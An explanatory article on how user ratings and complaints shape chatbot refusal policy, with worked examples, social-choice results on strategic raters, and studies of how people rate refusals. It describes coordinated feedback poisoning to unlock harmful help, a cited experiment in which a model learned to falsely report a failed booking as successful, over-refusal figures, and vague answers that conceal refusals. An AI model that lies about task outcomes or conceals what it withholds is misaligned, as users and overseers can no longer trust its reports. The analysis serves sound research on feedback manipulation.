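# How user feedback can distort or be used to manipulate AI refusal policy

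## How user reactions reach a chatbot's refusal behaviour

Companies train chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and put filters around them, so that they refuse requests for help with fraud, weapons, break-ins and similar harms. Every company makes some mistakes about what to refuse. When a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the person who asked it is often the only one who knows, so companies collect users' ratings, complaints and other reactions to find out where their systems refuse too much. But people also dislike correct refusals, and a thumbs-down looks the same whether the chatbot refused to explain a blood test or refused to explain how to empty someone else's bank account.

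### Refusals, mistaken and justified

A *refusal* is a chatbot's decision not to do some or all of what the user asked. For example, a user uploads a photograph of a mole and asks for a diagnosis, and the chatbot lists the warning signs but declines to name a disease. Whether a refusal is right depends on the company's rules. A *mistaken refusal*, or over-refusal, is a refusal of a request the rules allow, as when a patient asks what the numbers on her cholesterol test mean and is only told to see a doctor. A *justified refusal* is one the rules require, as when someone asks for a program to lock a stranger's files for ransom. *Harmful compliance* is doing what the rules require the chatbot to refuse, such as writing that program.

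Whether a refusal is mistaken depends on the company's own rules, which the company may knowingly apply too strictly. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters blocked almost every question about biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company feared that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, could not yet reliably separate dangerous questions from ordinary ones, and accepted that people with ordinary questions would be worse off. Anthropic still calls those blocks false positives. A company can therefore foresee that some refusals will be mistaken, and complaints about them tell it something it already knew. Anthropic's written rules for Claude also describe the risk of too much caution as just as real as the risk of harm.

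*Refusal policy* means everything that determines what a system refuses. It starts with written rules, which the model learns in training. A system prompt, a set of instructions that the AI company or a business customer places before the conversation, can loosen or tighten the defaults for a particular product. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers for dangerous content. When one of Fable 5's biology classifiers fires, the request goes to a less capable Anthropic model, called a fallback. The user sees only the outcome and may not know which part of the policy produced it. In one of Anthropic's examples, an airline instructs its customer-service chatbot not to discuss the weather, so a passenger who complains about the refusal is really complaining about the airline's instruction.

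### How users react

The best-known channel is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer, which collect *explicit feedback*, meaning feedback the user sends on purpose. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, a user who marks a response as bad can also pick a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", and add a comment. Companies also show users two answers to the same prompt side by side and ask which is better. Under *Feedback*, Google's policy for its developer site AI Studio, Google records every option shown and the user's choice. If one option is a refusal and the other an answer, the user has little reason to vote for the refusal, even when the rules require it.

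Many people never press a feedback button, but a company can infer their displeasure from the record when they type an annoyed follow-up, rephrase the request or leave. This is called *implicit feedback*. Human reviewers see some of it. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and write better ones, which Google uses to improve its models.

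The effect of cancelled subscriptions on refusal behaviour is harder to establish. Google says it collects subscription information on Gemini users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists "usage patterns" among the figures the company consults before a launch. Neither statement shows a link between cancellations and refusal rules.

Reports of wrongly blocked requests are the most direct channel, and the most useful for finding errors that nobody would think to look for. For example, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns software developers that filters against weapons research may react to the strings of letters and digits that label versions of their code. Anthropic asks users who encounter these blocks to contact its support staff so that it can make the filters more accurate.

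Users can only report what they can see, however. Fable 5 at first had a hidden safeguard that weakened its help to people developing advanced AI models. After protests, ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's account for developers, announced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* that users would see a notice whenever the safeguard intervened. It invited them to press thumbs-down on the notice or file an appeal, and promised to use the reports to tune its classifiers. It also warned that people can work around a visible safeguard more easily, so Anthropic would have to make it broader. The company expected this to cause more mistaken refusals for a while, which would give users more to complain about.

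That episode began in public, on social media and in the press. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) gathered complaints from GitHub (a site where programmers share code and report faults), X and Reddit. One scientist reported that the filters fired in a session where he had typed only "hello!". Another user could not get help with a résumé for a job in application security. Anthropic announced the change to the hidden safeguard that same evening, and its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Public pressure can also lead to more refusals. According to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, OpenAI restricted what teenagers can learn from ChatGPT about weapons, even through questions that appear harmless, after a wrongful-death lawsuit and a public apology by its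 chief executive over a shooting. The order of events suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

### What a rating hands over

Rating a chatbot's answer sends the company much more than the rating. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, individual ChatGPT users can opt out of training on their conversations, but if they then rate an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around it. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a consumer rates an answer, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity before using it, and may train models on it. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, separately from the user's account, and may use it to develop machine-learning technology. Even if a Gemini user has switched off the setting that lets Google keep chats,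 sending feedback shares their last 24 hours of chats with Google.

Business customers get more protection, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on their data by default. However, Anthropic treats an employee's thumbs rating as permission to train unless the organisation has turned the button off, according to the commercial version of its *Is my data used for model training?* OpenAI asks the organisation to opt in first.

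Most of this wording covers what the companies *may* do and leaves open whether a given rating is ever used in training. OpenAI's 2025 statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* goes further, listing thumbs ratings among the signals the company uses to teach its models to apply their written principles.

A trained reviewer who can see the surrounding conversation can tell whether the user asked about a blood test or asked for ransomware. A count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings doesn't include that information.

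### From a reaction to a rule

Training is the least visible route from users' reactions to refusal policy. According to OpenAI, engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text, train it further on examples of ideal responses, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the engineers' system scores each one on several *reward signals*, including whether it is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the rules and whether users like it. Over many repetitions, the system adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

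The scores have to come from somewhere. During training the model writes great numbers of responses that no user has ever seen, let alone rated. A *reward model* fills the gap. It is a separate model that engineers train on past human judgements to predict how highly people would rate a new response. In the usual recipe the judgements come in pairs, where a person preferred response A to response B, and the engineers adjust the reward model's scores, written *r*, until they fit the formula

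probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores correspond to an even chance. If A leads by one point, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time; with a lead of two points, 88%. Once the scores fit the past judgements, the reward model can score anything, including refusals on subjects that no rater ever encountered. That is its use, and also the danger. If people who received justified refusals marked them down, the reward model will predict low ratings for justified refusals in general. (OpenAI did not spell out whether its own thumbs signal took this form.)

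How much such a prediction changes the chatbot depends on its weight relative to the other signals. Suppose a user asks for ransomware. A signal for following the rules gives a refusal 0.8 and an answer 0.2, while a signal for user ratings gives the refusal 0.1 and the answer 0.9. If the rules signal counts three times as much as the ratings, the refusal wins by 2.5 to 1.5. If the two count equally, the answer wins by 1.1 to 0.9, even though the rules have not changed. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI says the relative weighting of its real signals shapes the behaviour that training produces.

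A company can also use reactions to choose between finished versions. In an A/B test, it gives a new version to a small group of users while the rest keep the old one, then compares the results. OpenAI runs these tests after automated evaluations, hands-on trials by experts and safety checks, and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measures are totals, so they don't show which answers caused a change. If the share of thumbs-down ratings falls from 2.0% to 1.8%, the new version may be answering more harmless questions about cholesterol or more questions it should refuse. The results can still strongly influence a launch. OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because of good user signals, despite the misgivings of some expert testers, and withdrew it within days.

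The remaining route is through staff, who read complaints and then rewrite rules, change a system prompt or adjust a filter. A filter typically gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces mistaken refusals but also lets through more dangerous requests. Retraining the filter can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other as much, but it takes longer. For Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic rewrote the rules defining what the filter should catch, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the filter and checked that it still caught dangerous research. In the company's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic credits feedback from those experts for shaping the new rules. Users' complaints may have added urgency, but the company does not say that user ratings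 determined the rules.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, presents the company's changes to safeguards as a response to customer feedback. It promises about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity filters in an average session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of that drop comes from correcting filter errors and part from a new rule that lets the model search for software vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't measure only corrected errors.

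### One person's case and everyone's rule

A company can correct a mistaken refusal for the affected user without changing the rules for everyone else. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes one such arrangement. By default, Anthropic blocks some security work that is useful to both defenders and criminals, such as testing whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. Security professionals can apply for an exemption, and the company aims to decide within two business days. Approval covers only one organisation and does not unblock ransomware or mass data theft. If Anthropic approves the wrong applicant, only that applicant gains the extra access, and the company knows whose access to withdraw.

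A *systemic correction* changes refusal policy for all users, so a mistake in it can affect any of them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI, and most of its refusal behaviour came from a single default. An error that affected one user in ten thousand would have affected 50,000 people a week. It would also have been hard to notice, because people rarely complain when they get an answer that the chatbot should have refused to give.

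When a security professional appeals against a block, Anthropic may correct the individual case, and it also uses the appeal to refine the safeguards for everyone. Correcting the case requires only a judgement about that applicant, but refining the safeguards requires some reason to think that other people's cases are similar.

### Distortion and manipulation

Feedback can mislead a company through *distortion* or *manipulation*. In distortion, people report their reactions honestly, but the combined feedback still gives the wrong picture. In manipulation, people give feedback in order to mislead. A man who asks how to get into his former wife's email account, gets a refusal and presses thumbs-down is honestly reporting that he found the response unhelpful. If he and fifty friends agree to mark down every refusal on the subject until the chatbot complies, that is *feedback poisoning*, the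 use of dishonest or strategic feedback to change how a model behaves for everyone.

The remedies for distortion and manipulation differ. To counter manipulation, a company can look for suspicious accounts and discount their feedback. In *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, Anthropic reserves the right to stop processing notices, after a warning, from people who often submit manifestly unfounded ones. Privacy protections may hinder such checks. Once Anthropic has removed the link between ratings and users, it is presumably harder to tell that a hundred ratings came from one person, unless the company checked beforehand.

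These measures do nothing to prevent distortion, because there are no dishonest accounts to find. OpenAI observed that honest ratings can favour more agreeable responses and so encourage *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. A company could therefore remove every false rating from its data and still train its chatbot to give in to users.

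## Why the users who complain are a biased sample

Most people who get a refusal never report it, and the few who do may differ from the rest. Some people affected by a refusal policy have no way to give feedback. If a company sets out to reduce complaints, a fall in complaints becomes less reliable evidence that the policy has improved.

### Self-selection

*Self-selection bias* arises when people decide for themselves whether to give feedback. According to *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022), customers with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to post an online rating than those with middling ones, so ratings often don't reflect the opinion of customers as a whole.

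*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes the same weakness in thumbs ratings of chatbots: users often rate no more than a few per cent of conversations, and dissatisfied users rate more often than satisfied ones. To measure the effect, Morandi and Viswanathan took a public collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored, treated the scores as the truth, and simulated users who rated only some of the answers. The plain average of the simulated ratings missed the true share of satisfactory answers by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on the strength of the simulated bias. Real users may be more or less biased than the simulated ones. The paper also cites a live system where ratings put quality at 34% and a corrected estimate put it at 83%, but that case comes from an earlier publication by the same researchers.

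The researchers reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points by grouping conversations by topic, estimating quality within each topic, and weighting each topic by its share of all conversations. This worked only when they supplied rough figures for how often users give a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh thumbs-up. Without those figures, their estimates were off by 22 to 33 points, because different situations can produce the same counts. For example, 60 complaints about mistaken refusals could come from 300 mistaken refusals if 20% of the affected users complain, or from 2,000 if 3% do.

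Even a perfect correction for this bias would not tell the company whether a refusal was right. Morandi and Viswanathan count a response as good if a person would rate it satisfactory. If a man were refused help getting into his former wife's email account, a perfect correction would accurately count him as dissatisfied, even though the refusal was right.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a chatbot refuses 10,000 requests in a week, and users give a thumbs-down to 4% of the justified refusals and 6% of the mistaken ones.

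| | Refusals | Share thumbed down | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified | 9,000 | 4% | 360 |
| Mistaken | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4.2% | 420 |

Users are 1.5 times as likely to complain about a mistaken refusal as about a correct one, but 86% of complaints are about correct refusals because correct refusals are nine times as common. Users would have to thumb down 36% of mistaken refusals for complaints to split evenly between the two.

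Now suppose managers ask the team in charge of refusals to halve the complaints, a cut of 210. Fixing every mistaken refusal, which no real team could do, would remove only 60. The other 150 would have to come from justified refusals, and since only 4% of those draw a complaint, the team would have to answer 3,750 requests that the chatbot should have refused. A team that couldn't tell the two kinds apart and loosened its filters evenly would have to answer 5,000 requests, including 4,500 that the chatbot should have refused.

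The result depends heavily on the ratio of nine to one. If half the refusals were mistaken, the same complaint rates would produce 300 complaints about mistaken refusals and 200 about justified ones, so most of the complainers would be right. Something like this may have happened with Fable 5's first biology filters, since most people who ask about biology are presumably not building weapons. To interpret its complaints, a company needs to know roughly what share of its refusals are mistaken, which it can't work out from the complaints alone.

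### People harmed by an answer

When the chatbot answers one of the 3,750 requests it should have refused, the person who asked stops complaining, and the person harmed doesn't complain either. A woman whose former husband gets into her email with a chatbot's help never sees the conversation, so she can't rate it, and she may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

When a chatbot wrongly refuses a request, it hurts the user, who can complain about it, while harmful compliance often hurts somebody else. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out a similar split in lending, where a bad loan mainly hurts the lender and a wrongly rejected application mainly hurts the applicant.

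Training can build this bias into the model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model on many people's pooled comparisons of responses. It proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the trained model behaves as if it picked one rater at random for each request and responded as that person would choose. If 90% of the raters want an answer to a request and 10% want a refusal, the model answers about 90% of the time. The mix of raters therefore determines how often the model refuses, and the preferences of people outside the pool have no weight.

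The pool of people who supply training data can be very small. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) reports that five contractors supplied half of one early dataset and about 20 workers supplied 80% of another. Unlike users who rate their own conversations, these paid workers had no personal interest in getting a particular request answered.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a remedy: a training objective that maximises total benefit without letting anyone's welfare fall below a chosen minimum. They tested it on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Ordinary training left some of these people worse off than choosing responses at random would have. Adding the minimum limited their losses but lowered the average benefit somewhat. But the method needs each person's preferences as an input, so somebody would have to represent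 the woman whose email is at stake, and a company's written rules are one way to do that.

Feedback sometimes leaves out what happens to the user later. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that people may rate a response highly before its bad effects appear. For example, a user may give a crash-diet plan a thumbs-up and fall ill from it a month later.

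### Selective labels

A lender finds out whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. D'Amour credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with naming this the *selective labels* problem in 2017. He ran into it as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning to approve small loans. Repayment records showed whether the model was right to reject someone a loan officer had approved, but there were no records for people the model approved and the officer had rejected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court or committed another crime.

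A company that considers loosening a filter has the same difficulty. Suppose a new filter would answer 2,000 of the 10,000 requests in the worked example. If all 2,000 answers would lead to harm, the new filter makes 2,000 more mistakes than the old one. If none would, it makes 2,000 fewer. The record of past refusals contains no outcomes that would narrow this range. D'Amour sets out the general result, which he takes from work by Ben-Michael and colleagues. In the simplest case,

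width of the range = (1 + *c*) × share of cases that the old system refused and the new one would accept

where *c* is the cost of a wrong refusal relative to a wrong acceptance. In the example the share is 0.2, and if both mistakes cost the same, the width is 0.4 mistakes per request. A company can narrow the range by running a strict and a permissive policy on two randomly chosen groups, because the permissive one reveals outcomes that the strict one hides. It could reasonably do this with questions about cholesterol. It couldn't hand out ransomware at random to see what happens.

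A lender eventually learns whether a loan it approved is repaid, but a chatbot company rarely finds out what a user did with an answer. Rejecting a loan application also prevents a default on that loan, whereas a user can take a refused question to another chatbot.

A company doesn't see what refused users would have done with an answer, which makes it hard to tell whether its rules are too strict. For example, a company that blocks questions about exploiting software flaws has little way of learning how many of the people it turned away were defending their own systems. It can still find mistaken refusals, because a reviewer can read a refused request and decide whether the rules allowed it.

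### Complaints as a target

Complaints carry some information until someone tries to reduce them. In the worked example, 10% of all refusals are mistaken, compared with 14% of those that draw a complaint. A sudden rise in complaints on one subject may also point to a faulty filter. But under *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to stop measuring well once people make it a target.

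The team in the example can reach its target of 210 complaints by fixing all 1,000 mistaken refusals and answering 3,750 requests it should refuse. It can also reach the target by leaving every mistaken refusal in place and answering 5,250 requests it should refuse, since 4% of 5,250 is 210. A manager who sees only the total can't tell which the team did. The team might also lower the count without refusing any less, because a vague answer that silently leaves out part of what the user wanted may draw fewer complaints than an open refusal. When Anthropic secretly weakened Fable 5's help to AI developers, the developers saw no notice they could thumb down.

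A model in training can find such shortcuts without anyone intending it. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to earn good ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the chatbot badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Because the users were simulated and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it would with real ratings.

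### Strategic reporting

All the complaints in the worked example are honest. Suppose the owners of another 200 accounts agree to file five reports each against refusals to help people get into someone else's email. Their 1,000 reports would make up 70% of the new total of 1,420, and honest complaints about mistaken refusals would fall from 14% of the total to 4%. If the team works through subjects in order of how many reports they attract, it will start with the subject the group chose.

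*Social choice theory*, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one decision, helps explain why such tactics are hard to rule out. A decision rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get an outcome they like better by misreporting what they want, whatever the others report. Suppose three people choose how strict a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest choices are 2, 5 and 8. If the company uses the average, the result is 5, but the person who wants 2 can lower it to about 4.3 by reporting 0. If the company uses the median, or middle value, the same lie leaves the result at 5.

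The median works because strictness runs along a single line and each person prefers results closer to their own choice. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows that no similar method works for choices in general. It applies to rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, when people may rank the options in any order. Every such rule has at least one of these drawbacks: one voter always decides, at most two outcomes can ever win, or somebody can sometimes gain by lying.

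Suppose five raters rank three responses to a borderline chemistry question: a full answer, a partial answer with warnings, and a refusal. Each response gets two points for a first place and one for a second. Three raters prefer the partial answer, then the full answer, then the refusal. The other two prefer the full answer, then the partial answer, then the refusal. If everyone ranks honestly, the partial answer wins by 8 points to 7. But if those two raters pretend to prefer the refusal to the partial answer, the partial answer drops to 6 points and the full answer wins.

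This way of scoring is the Borda count. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), building on earlier work, proves that reinforcement learning from human feedback in its basic form picks the same winner as the Borda count. A rater who understands this can therefore gain by lying about their preferences.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what must be given up to prevent raters from manipulating training. In its model, raters compare pairs of responses, and each wants the finished chatbot to suit them. The paper shows that two existing methods of training on ratings from people who disagree are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. With one of these methods, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case make the result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating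 a preference about a feature that none of the raters really cares about.

Making a training method strategyproof, so that no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, can greatly reduce its benefit. In the worst case, any such method achieves at most 1/*k* of the average benefit of the best policy, where *k* is the number of raters, or at most a tenth with ten raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof training method amounts to a strategyproof vote, so it must either always follow one rater or always choose between the same two options, and either can suit the other raters very badly.

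Under additional assumptions, a method can be approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of a response, and chooses the policy that does best on a pessimistic estimate of those medians. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying roughly halves when each rater supplies four times as many comparisons. With enough raters and comparisons, the chosen policy approaches the best one.

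The method would be hard to apply to thumbs ratings of refusals. It requires knowing which ratings came from the same person, but Anthropic, for one, removes the link to the user before using a rating. Few users rate often enough for anyone to estimate their preferences. The method also assumes that a policy can combine any level of one feature with any level of another, but a chatbot can't both give full instructions for ransomware and withhold them.

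Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more hopeful result by letting the chatbot vary its response to the same request. Each rater votes for one of two responses to each request, and the chatbot gives each response in proportion to its votes. The votes don't record how strongly anyone feels, so nobody can gain by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this scheme is strategyproof if each rater values a response as a weighted sum of its features, and that ordinary pooled training comes close to the scheme if raters consistently choose what they prefer.

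Counting strong preferences no more than weak ones has a drawback. If most people mildly want something that a few people have strong reasons to oppose, the majority mostly gets its way, and the outcome can fall arbitrarily far short of the best one. The losses were limited in four sets of real preferences, which included choices about kidney allocation and chatbot responses. Requests that could harm a third party look more like the case with large losses, since many users would like slightly fewer refusals and a few people could lose their savings.

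A strategyproof rule would do little about the 200 accounts. It removes the reward for lying about what you want, but the man who wants his former wife's password has no need to lie, since his honest thumbs-down already pushes the chatbot towards answering. The rule also assumes that each voter is a different person, but the 200 accounts may belong to ten people.

Kim and colleagues deal more directly with groups. They propose a limit, based on a group's share of the raters, on how far that group can change the outcome by misreporting. They show that basic training breaks this limit, because when raters split almost evenly between two responses, a tiny shift in the ratings switches the chatbot from always giving one to always giving the other. Their own method keeps to the limit, but it estimates each group's share from the ratings, so ten people with 200 accounts would have the influence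 of 200 people.

### Users who leave without complaining

Complaints can also make over-refusal look rarer than it is. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between *voice*, which means complaining to a disappointing organisation in the hope that it improves, and *exit*, which means leaving it. Voice takes effort and works only if somebody listens, whereas chatbot users can easily switch to a competitor, so some may leave without complaining.

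In the worked example, 940 of the 1,000 people who met a mistaken refusal don't report it. If half of the other 60 leave instead of complaining, complaints fall from 420 to 390, and the share about mistaken refusals falls from 14% to 8%. The company's figures look better, though it has lost some of the customers with the best reason to complain. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that dissatisfied users rate more often than satisfied ones, which can be true even if most dissatisfied users stay silent.

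Some users don't know they have anything to complain about. If a chatbot tells a patient to ask her doctor about her cholesterol results, she may assume that the rules forbid an explanation. Others don't know where to complain. Some of the public complaints about Fable 5 appeared on GitHub, which probably has more programmers than patients asking about blood tests. Some groups of users are therefore probably less likely to complain, and a company that fixes what it hears about may neglect them.

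Usage figures show when users leave but not why. A user who stops asking medical questions may have given up after repeated refusals or may have recovered.

A single complaint can still be valuable if the company can check it. When a scientist reported that Fable 5's filters fired after he typed "hello!", Anthropic only had to look at the session to see whether he was right, even if he wasn't a typical user. But it couldn't tell from his report how many other people had met the same fault and left without complaining.

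## How people rate refusals

In the worked example, users gave a thumbs-down to 4% of justified refusals and 6% of mistaken ones. Those rates are hypothetical, but researchers have measured reactions to refusals in votes on a public website, in experiments with paid participants and in logs of real conversations. People rate refusals far below answers, whatever the reason. They tend to rate justified refusals somewhat higher than mistaken ones, but the difference is too small for a single rating to show whether the refusal was justified.

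### Refusals compared with answers

Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor types a request, reads responses from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these contests, each with one request. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. The classifier separated refusals on grounds of ethics, law or safety, which Pasch calls ethical refusals, from refusals for lack of ability, such as having no access to today's gold price. Its labels matched the hand labels for 88% of the responses held back for testing.

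| Response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

An ethical refusal won 4% of the time against an ordinary answer, and a refusal for lack of ability won 13%. The chatbots that refuse most might also be worse in other ways, so Pasch controlled for the two chatbots being compared, the length of the responses and their similarity to the request. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a refusal for lack of ability by 21.

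Arena voters see the refusal next to another chatbot's response, which is often the answer they wanted. Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude see only the refusal and may not know that an answer was possible. The Arena result therefore applies most directly to the side-by-side comparisons that companies sometimes show their users.

People may prefer even a false answer to none. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, paid 599 US adults to each rate 18 chatbot responses to general questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. Some answers were correct and others were false, and the researchers had prompted chatbots to write the false ones. One group saw only answers, and the other four saw two or four refusals among the 18 responses. The experiment appears to be about inability to answer, not safety, since the chatbot wrote in every refusal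 that it was unable to answer. In two of the groups, it added that it had found too little information or conflicting information.

On a five-point satisfaction scale, participants rated answers about 1.9 points above refusals, but correct answers only about 0.75 points above false ones. False answers therefore scored about 1.5 points above refusals, even though participants rated the false answers as less accurate. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users' dissatisfaction alone is not enough evidence to loosen a refusal policy. Their experiment supports this for questions the chatbot can't answer reliably, and people who want something forbidden are probably no more forgiving of refusals.

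Participants judged the system as a whole less harshly. When they rated its competence, trustworthiness and usefulness at the end, the five groups gave much the same scores. Only people who especially dislike uncertainty differed, rating the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. A company that counts ratings of single responses could therefore get a much worse impression of its refusals than one that asks customers what they think of the product. However, the participants spent about 15 minutes on questions that someone else had chosen, so they lost little when the system refused.

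### The wording of a refusal

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the style of a refusal matters. They paid 480 people in the United States to rate eight responses each, or 3,840 in all, on seven-point scales, with responses in five styles. The average satisfaction scores below come from the paper's regression results.

| Style | What the chatbot does | Satisfaction |
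|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Answers the question | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | Gives vague, general information without saying that it is holding anything back | 4.1 |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | 2.8 |
| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | 2.8 |
| Direct refusal | Declines in a few words | 2.1 |

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance, a vague answer that withholds the dangerous details, because it annoys people much less than an open refusal. But people prefer it partly because it hides the refusal. Participants rated the vague answer 4.4 for openness about what the chatbot had decided to disclose, slightly above the 4.25 they gave a refusal with reasons. If a patient asks about her cholesterol results and gets only generalities about healthy living, she may assume the chatbot can offer nothing more, and neither report a mistaken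 refusal nor look for the answer elsewhere.

Giving a reason for a refusal makes users more satisfied with it, but the gain was smaller when refusals were more frequent. When Nahar and colleagues included two refusals among the 18 responses, a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four refusals, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. In the Arena votes, ethical refusals that were longer by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) won 9 percentage points more often. That may have little to do with refusing, since responses in general won about 8 points more often with the same extra length.

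Companies' chatbots also word their refusals differently. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts models' refusals by the reason they give. About 70% cited ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited a policy and 1% cited a lack of ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals, while OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. (Pasch's ethical category covers both kinds of refusal, because it includes a bare "I cannot help with that" in reply to a question about hacking.) If users prefer explained refusals to bare ones, as they did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, two chatbots that refuse the same requests could get different ratings. A company comparing them might conclude that the lower-rated one refuses too much.

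Reward models may rate refusals differently than users do. Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o score the same five styles. The models often ranked partial compliance last, and several ranked direct refusal first when the prompt included a malicious motive. Training a chatbot on these scores would push it in a different direction from training it on the participants' ratings.

### Justified and mistaken refusals

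Zheng and colleagues also gave each participant a motive for every request. For example, a participant asked "How do vaccines work?" either as a medical student or as someone writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines are harmful. The requests themselves looked harmless. For half of the participants, the chatbot answered the well-meant requests and refused the malicious ones. For the other half, it did the reverse.

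The paper's best-known result concerns how ethically appropriate participants found each response. The style of the response had an *eta squared* of 0.219, and the user's motive had one of 0.0004. Eta squared measures how much of the variation in a set of ratings goes with a particular factor:

η² = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

If two people rate a refusal 2 and 4, and two others rate an answer 5 and 7, the overall average is 4.5. The refusal averages 3 and the answer 6, each 1.5 from the overall average, so the variation due to the type of response is 4 × 1.5² = 9. Each rating is 1 point from the average for its type, which leaves 4 × 1² = 4 unexplained. Eta squared is the explained share of the total variation, 9/13, or about 0.69. In the experiment, the style of the response accounted for about 22% of the variation in ethical ratings,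 and the motive for 0.04%.

The figure for motive compares all malicious requests with all well-meant ones, whether the chatbot answered or refused, so it doesn't measure whether people care if a refusal was deserved. If people approve when the chatbot refuses a malicious user and disapprove when it helps one, the two reactions largely cancel out. The more relevant factor is whether the response suited the motive. Its eta squared was 0.013, about thirty times the figure for motive but still far below the figure for style. Participants rated responses 0.38 points less appropriate on average when the chatbot refused well-meant requests or answered malicious ones.

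Adding up the terms of the paper's most detailed regression gives an average for each combination of motive and response. In the study, a mistaken refusal is one that turns down a well-meant request, and a justified refusal is one that turns down a malicious request.

| Response | Satisfaction, well-meant | Satisfaction, malicious | Appropriateness, well-meant | Appropriateness, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
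| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

Participants were about 0.7 points more satisfied with a justified direct refusal than with a mistaken one, and found it about one point more appropriate. The paper's text states the opposite, that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than people with innocent ones. That conclusion relies on individual regression terms that can't be interpreted separately, because the regression has terms for the motive, the response and whether the two match, and the first two determine the third. Only the totals of these terms are meaningful, and they agree with the averages in the paper's simpler regression.

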